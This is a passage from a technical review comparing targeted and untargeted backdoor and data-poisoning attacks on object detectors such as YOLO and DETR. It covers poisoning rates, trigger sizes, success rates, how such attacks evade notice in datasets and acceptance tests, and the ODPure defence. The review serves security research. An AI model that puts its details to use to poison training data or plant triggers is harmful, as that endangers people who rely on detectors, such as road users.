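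ODPure is too slow for driving. It takes about 15 seconds per image on an RTX 3090, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 208 metres in that time. Zeng and colleagues suggest using it for now to clean datasets and audit recorded images. The diffusion model takes up most of the time, so using fewer blurred and restored copies of each image would make ODPure faster. With a single copy, the chessboard's success rate on COCO with YOLOv5 was 30.0%, compared with 25.4% for all 45. The loss of protection was larger on VOC, where the success rate was 37.4% with one copy and 20.8% with 45. If the restoration time is proportional to the number of copies, a single copy would take about a third of a second, which is still ten times the interval between frames at 30 images a second.

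## How untargeted and targeted attacks compare in poison cost and stealth

An attacker who only wants a detector to fail may not need a target class, and omitting it could affect the amount of poisoned data needed in two opposing ways. The network has less to learn, because it doesn't have to learn which class should turn into which and the trigger can always mean "no object here". But the trigger has to override the features of all 80 COCO classes, whereas an attack that hides only people has to override those of one. Most papers test only one kind of attack, so their results can't show which effect is larger.

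Three papers tested untargeted and targeted attacks in the same setup. Dunnett and colleagues used the BadDet+ penalty both to hide objects and to give them a chosen class. Liu and colleagues trained DETR on six attack goals, three with a target class and three without. *AnywhereDoor* (Lu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) built detectors that respond to many triggers, some affecting one class and others affecting every class.

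### The attacks side by side

In the table, "data" marks a poison-only attack and "training" marks a training-control attack. Clean mAP losses are in points unless a percentage sign follows. The BadDet+ rows give results on COCO.

| Attack | What the attacker changes besides the images | Poisoning rate | Access | Trigger | Clean mAP lost | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, generation (targeted) | adds a false box | 10% of images | data | 9 × 9 pixels | under 10% | false person at 95–98% of triggers |
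| Chan and colleagues, regional misclassification (targeted) | class of marked objects | 30% of images | data | 29 × 29 pixels | under 10% | 59–88% of objects become "person" |
| Chan and colleagues, global misclassification (targeted) | class of every object | 30% of images | data | 49 × 49 pixels | under 10% | 47–76% of objects become "person" |
| Chan and colleagues, disappearance (targeted) | deletes boxes of persons | 20% of images | data | 29 × 29 pixels | under 10% | 55–80% of persons vanish |
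| Luo and colleagues (untargeted) | shrinks boxes to zero | 5% of objects | data | 1% of the object's box | 0.5–1.0 | mAP falls to 8–14 |
| Cheng and colleagues (untargeted) | nothing | 10% or 100% of images | data | 30 × 30 pixels, five per image | 0.2–0.8 | 51–94% of objects vanish |
| Baek and colleagues (untargeted, latency) | adds many false boxes | 5–20% of frames | data | patch, or noise across the frame | up to 9.9 on AP50, perhaps with the trigger | NMS up to 38 times slower |
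| Zhang and colleagues, Detector Collapse (untargeted) | loss function | 10% of images | training | 1/64 of the image | 0.8–2.6 | mAP falls to 0.4–13.5 |
| Dunnett and colleagues, misclassification (targeted) | class and loss function | 50% of images | training | a tenth of the object's shorter side | 0.8–5.7 | 97–99% of objects get the target class |
| Dunnett and colleagues, disappearance (untargeted) | loss function and boxes | 50% of images | training | a tenth of the object's shorter side | 0.9–6.0 | 97–98% of objects vanish |
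| Lu and colleagues, removal (both kinds) | boxes, plus a learned trigger | 50% of each batch | training | 30 × 30 pixels, repeated over the whole image | 1.2–3.2 | 95–100% of all objects vanish, or 54–98% of a chosen class |
| Liu and colleagues (both kinds) | boxes or classes | 30% or 70% of images | training | 50 × 50 pixels, any position | 0.1–7.8 on AP50 | 79–100% success, averaged over positions |

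Readers can't use the table to rank the attacks, because the detectors, datasets and definitions of success differ from row to row. Chan and colleagues report only that their poisoned models lose less than 10% on clean images, but the loss varies between models. On Faster R-CNN with COCO, the four models' clean scores range from 38.6 (generation) to 35.3 (global misclassification). These scores fall as the poisoning rate rises from 10% to 30%, so the type of attack may have no effect on them.

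### From percentages to counts

How much work a 5% poisoning rate takes compared with a 10% rate depends on the dataset and on what the percentage counts. PASCAL VOC's 2007 edition has 2,501 training and 2,510 validation images, and developers commonly train on both. A 10% rate means poisoning 501 of those images, or 1,655 if developers add the 2012 edition's 11,540 images. Luo's attacker marks 5% of COCO's objects, which is roughly 40,000 objects, or 24 to 80 times the number of images poisoned in VOC.

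Triggers and annotation changes should be counted separately. Chan's global misclassification attack on COCO puts one trigger in each of about 35,400 images, which is fewer triggers than Luo's attack requires. But it also relabels every object in those images as "person", which could change the labels of close to 250,000 boxes, minus those already labeled "person".

A script makes these changes in minutes, so the attacker's main difficulty is gaining influence over the dataset. An attacker who publishes a complete altered copy of COCO controls all of it and can choose any poisoning rate. If the attacker instead posts photographs online and hopes that a developer will collect them, they may never get 35,000 into a single dataset. In that case, an attack that needs a 1% rate may be possible when one that needs 30% is not.

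As with Detector Collapse, the main difficulty in a training-control attack is getting to train the customer's model, not poisoning more images. Lu and colleagues poison half of every batch during training, four of eight images on VOC and eight of sixteen on COCO. If they chose the images at random, about 97% of the dataset would have carried a trigger at least once after five passes. Nobody else sees the batches, so they had no reason to poison fewer images.

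Liu's attack also adds little computation. It lengthened 50 passes of training from 3,868 to at most 3,894 seconds, an increase of 0.7%, and raised peak GPU memory from 8.98 to 9.30 gigabytes. Because it trains with the ordinary detection loss, much of the attack might work through poisoned data alone, although the attacker couldn't then redraw the triggers on every pass.

Liu and colleagues poison 70% of the images for their disappearance attacks, but it is unclear how many images that is. They name COCO as the dataset, which would mean about 83,000 poisoned images. However, one pass through the dataset took 76 seconds on a single RTX 4090. Processing COCO's 118,000 images in that time would require more than 1,500 images a second, which is implausibly fast for training DETR. Their results also use VOC's class names, such as "aeroplane" and "motorbike". If they used the 2012 edition of VOC,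 70% is at most about 8,100 images.

### One trigger for every class, or one for each

AnywhereDoor offers the most direct evidence that untargeted attacks are easier. Its attacker trains a small network, the trigger generator, together with the detector. The generator receives two lists with one entry per class. A 1 in the removal list makes objects of that class vanish, and a 1 in the generation list makes them appear. To turn persons into cars, the attacker sets "person" to 1 in the removal list and "car" to 1 in the generation list. The generator turns each list into a patch of 30 by 30 pixels, adds the two patches together and repeats the result over the whole image, changing no pixel by more than 5% of the brightness range. For COCO, the detector can therefore combine 81 removal patterns and 81 generation patterns instead of learning more than 6,000 separate triggers.

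Lu and colleagues report these success rates, in percent:

| Dataset and detector | Remove all classes | Remove one class | Mislabel all classes | Turn one class into another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 97.5 | 86.2 | 97.8 | 80.6 |
| VOC, DETR | 96.6 | 91.1 | 99.6 | 83.0 |
| VOC, YOLOv3 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 95.6 | 52.2 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 97.1 | 54.1 | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| COCO, DETR | 94.9 | 55.5 | 98.6 | 59.6 |
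| COCO, YOLOv3 | 96.5 | 54.7 | 79.6 | 31.4 |

The untargeted attack outperforms the targeted one in all twelve comparisons. However, it needs only one trigger, while targeted removal needs a different trigger for each class, all planted in the same model. Targeted removal on Faster R-CNN falls from 86.2% on VOC, which has 20 classes, to 54.1% on COCO, which has 80, while untargeted removal barely changes. The targeted attack's disadvantage therefore seems to come from the number of triggers. An attacker who only wants to make people vanish would need one trigger, and Lu and colleagues note that a classic attack can work well for that goal alone.

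The misclassification figures are also hard to compare because the two attacks have different success criteria. In the procedure that Lu and colleagues print, untargeted misclassification succeeds whenever the detector no longer reports the original class at that location, even if the object simply vanishes. The targeted version succeeds only if the chosen class appears. Damage to the model can therefore inflate the untargeted success rate. After pruning had cut the clean mAP of the VOC Faster R-CNN from 53.1 to 18.3, untargeted misclassification still counted as successful 90.0% of the time, compared with 9.1% for targeted misclassification.

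A targeted attack also has to leave other classes unaffected, which its success rate doesn't measure. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors don't fully achieve this, especially when the attacker targets a frequent class such as "person". An untargeted attack has no other classes to preserve, which is an advantage for an attacker who doesn't mind suppressing every detection in the image.

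### Replacing a class and removing an object

Dunnett and colleagues come closer to a fair test, because each of their models has a single trigger. They first repeated Chan's regional misclassification attack on COCO. All three detectors reported the target class on more than 99% of marked objects, which is almost perfect by the usual measure. But the detectors often kept the correct box as well, and still found the true class on 76% of marked objects in FCOS, 58% in DINO and 45% in Faster R-CNN. The attack had mostly added a second label instead of replacing the correct one.

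Subtracting these figures from 100 gives the percentage of objects whose true class the detector no longer found. Dunnett and colleagues define success for disappearance the same way, so the two kinds of attack can be compared directly. The table gives these percentages for COCO and for real signs with triggers at fixed positions. "Data" means poisoned data alone.

| Test and detector | Data, class changed (targeted) | Data, box deleted (untargeted) | BadDet+, class changed (targeted) | BadDet+, object hidden (untargeted) |
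|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, FCOS | 24.1 | 35.1 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 55.3 | 39.7 | 96.8 | 98.5 |
| COCO, DINO | 41.7 | 97.4 | 98.5 | 97.6 |
| Real signs, FCOS | 18.8 | 14.5 | 55.6 | 59.6 |
| Real signs, Faster R-CNN | 1.0 | 0.5 | 73.2 | 62.0 |
| Real signs, DINO | 77.8 | 70.3 | 81.5 | 85.2 |
| Real signs, YOLOv5 | 78.2 | 35.5 | 69.1 | 65.6 |

When the attacker controls training, having a target class makes almost no difference to how often the attack suppresses an object's true class. On COCO, BadDet+ suppresses the true class on an average of 97.5% of objects with a target and 97.7% without one. On real signs, the averages are 69.8% and 68.1%. This is expected from the design, because both versions use the same penalty to suppress whatever class the marked object has.

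With poisoned data alone, deleting boxes works far better on DINO with COCO, while changing the class works far better on YOLOv5 with real signs. The YOLOv5 result may reflect how each edit affects the loss. A relabelled sign is still a positive example and directly trains the network against the old class, whereas a sign without a box becomes a small part of a very large background. These two columns are a less equal comparison, though. At the original 30% of images, the targeted attack marks about 35,400 COCO objects, while the untargeted attack marks 40,000 or 200,000, depending on whether the test used a rate of 5% or 25%.

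### Six goals on one detector

Liu and colleagues used the same detector, trigger and training routine for all their goals. The poisoning rate was 30% for both kinds of misclassification and 70% for both kinds of disappearance. The success rates below are averages over trigger positions across the whole image. Without a backdoor, the detector has an AP50 of 72.2.

| Goal | Success, targeted | Success, untargeted | Clean AP50, targeted | Clean AP50, untargeted |
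|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 82.6% | 79.1% | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| Disappearance | 99.4% | 90.6% | 71.7 | 71.1 |
| Generation | 99.6% | 96.9% | 72.2 | 64.4 |

Here the targeted version does better in every pair, which supports the view that affecting every class is harder. For disappearance, the definition of success probably explains part of the gap. By the paper's formula, the untargeted attack succeeds on an image only if every object in it vanishes. If each object vanished independently with a probability of 97.5%, the attack would succeed on an image with four objects only about 90% of the time. The targeted attack has to hide only the persons, and most images contain fewer persons than total objects.

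The ordering also reverses with a different trigger. Liu and colleagues tested an older method that blends a cartoon picture into the whole image at half opacity. Its success rate was 99.0% at making all objects disappear, but 31.5% at making only persons disappear. A detector may learn to associate a trigger that covers the whole image with an empty scene more easily than with the absence of a single class. Neither argument about class mapping predicts this dependence on the trigger.

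Whether an attack adds or hides objects matters more consistently than whether it is targeted. In Chan's experiments, adding a false person required poisoning 10% of the images with a trigger of 9 by 9 pixels, and succeeded at least 95% of the time. Hiding persons required twice the poisoning rate and a trigger with about ten times the area, and succeeded 55% to 80% of the time. Chan and colleagues explain that a generation attack only has to teach the network to recognise the trigger, whereas a disappearance attack also has to cancel the object's features.

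Without a target class, the attacker doesn't need to find enough objects of one kind. When Chan and colleagues changed the target of their disappearance attack from "person" to "sheep", they poisoned only 1% of the images instead of 20%. The success rate on Faster R-CNN fell from 67.3% to 37.2%, which they attribute to the shortage of sheep. Luo's attacker can mark any object, so this limit doesn't apply.

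### Stealth in the training data

A single missing box looks like an ordinary omission, while a bear labelled "person" is more suspicious because few annotators would make that mistake even once. For a single object, the untargeted edit is therefore harder to notice than the targeted one. This advantage disappears when the attacker adds boxes. Chan's generation attack adds one false "person" box of 30 by 60 pixels at each trigger, which could pass for an annotator's mistake. Event Burst Trigger fills background areas with overlapping boxes, which anyone who draws the annotations on the frame will see.

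Class totals can also reveal targeted attacks. Suppose 30% of the objects in a dataset are persons and an attacker relabels everything in 30% of the images as "person". If the images are typical, persons now make up 51% of the objects, and a developer who compares the file with the published statistics will notice. Deleting boxes at random leaves the class proportions unchanged.

Targeted attacks can have the advantage of a less noticeable trigger. Chan and colleagues found that generation and both kinds of misclassification still worked with an almost invisible trigger, at an opacity of 0.1, and that regional misclassification worked reasonably well with a trigger of 5 by 5 pixels. They make neither claim for disappearance, which worked better with a larger trigger. Hiding objects may therefore require a more visible trigger, whether or not the attack has a target class.

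Stealth in the data doesn't matter for training-control attacks such as AnywhereDoor, whose victims never see the annotation files.

### Stealth in the acceptance test

Before deployment, the customer's main evidence is the mAP on clean images, which is usually almost the same for targeted and untargeted attacks. In the BadDet+ tests on COCO, the two versions differ by at most 0.3 points on the same detector. On DETR, the targeted and untargeted versions of the misclassification and disappearance attacks differ by less than one point. Untargeted generation is the exception. It lowers AP50 by 7.8 points, compared with 0.1 for targeted generation, apparently because a detector trained to report nonexistent objects of any class also reports some when the trigger is absent.

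Mean average precision could in principle hide a targeted attack's damage to one class, because each of COCO's 80 classes contributes only 1/80 of the mean. Chan's results show little sign of such damage. On Faster R-CNN with COCO, the average precision for persons on clean images was 56.8 after the disappearance attack and between 57.6 and 58.4 after the other three attacks.

Training with a fainter trigger can make a detector less accurate on clean objects. When Liu and colleagues trained DETR with a faint pattern added to the pixels, the model labelled only 40% to 60% of clean objects correctly, compared with more than 90% for a patch that replaced the pixels. They suggest that the network couldn't detect the faint trigger and instead learned to connect ordinary image content with the target class. AnywhereDoor avoids this problem despite its small pixel changes, probably because it learns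 the trigger together with the detector and repeats it across the image.

Untargeted backdoors may survive better than targeted ones when customers fine-tune a model before using it. After fine-tuning, the success rate of AnywhereDoor's untargeted removal on VOC fell from 97.5% to 95.5%, while targeted removal fell from 86.2% to 76.5% and turning one class into another fell from 80.6% to 69.6%. The targeted triggers were weaker to begin with, so the test doesn't show that a single, well-trained targeted trigger would weaken as much.

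### Stealth when the trigger appears

An untargeted attack can be the least or the most conspicuous kind in a detector's output, depending on how many objects it affects. If one marked pedestrian is missing from a list of twelve objects, the remaining list looks normal. A mislabeled object still has a box, and a tracker or a second sensor can contradict its label. If the attacker only poisons the training data, the correct box often remains alongside the wrong one. Software could search for such pairs, although an ordinary detector also sometimes labels one vehicle both "car" and "truck".

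Scene-level attacks are easier to notice. A busy junction with no detections, or with hundreds of them, would look wrong to anyone watching the output, as would a street where every car is labelled as a person. Software can recognise flooding from the number of boxes alone, but an empty list could also mean that the scene is empty.

The failure may be obvious while its cause stays hidden. AnywhereDoor's trigger is so faint that altered images look unchanged, but the attacker needs access to the camera feed to change the pixels of the whole frame. Liu's trigger is a mug that anybody can carry into view. An investigator who replays the recording would have little reason to connect a mug on a table with the missing detections, though a chessboard patch on a stop sign would attract attention sooner.

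### Comparisons that nobody here has made

None of the studies discussed here compares targeted and untargeted disappearance attacks that use poisoned data alone, with the same trigger, the same number of marked objects and the same method of counting vanished objects. Such a comparison would isolate the effect of having a target class, but it would need to cover several classes, since results for "person" may not hold for "sheep". The most useful figure would be the smallest number of altered objects each attack needs to reach, say, 90% success at a fixed loss of clean mAP.

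For whole scenes, the closest test is Liu's on DETR, which compares an attack that makes the detector label every object as a person with one that makes it miss every object. Nobody has compared Sponge or Blinding with a targeted attack in which the attacker also controls the loss function. These comparisons include no targeted counterpart to latency backdoors, so it is unknown whether slowing a detector takes more poisoned data than making it mislabel a car.

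The evidence on stealth is even more limited, because it consists almost entirely of clean mAP. Researchers could mix deleted boxes, wrong classes and false boxes into a dataset at equal rates and record which ones human inspectors find. They could also show operators the output of an attacked detector and measure how long the operators take to notice a missing pedestrian, a mislabelled one and an empty frame.
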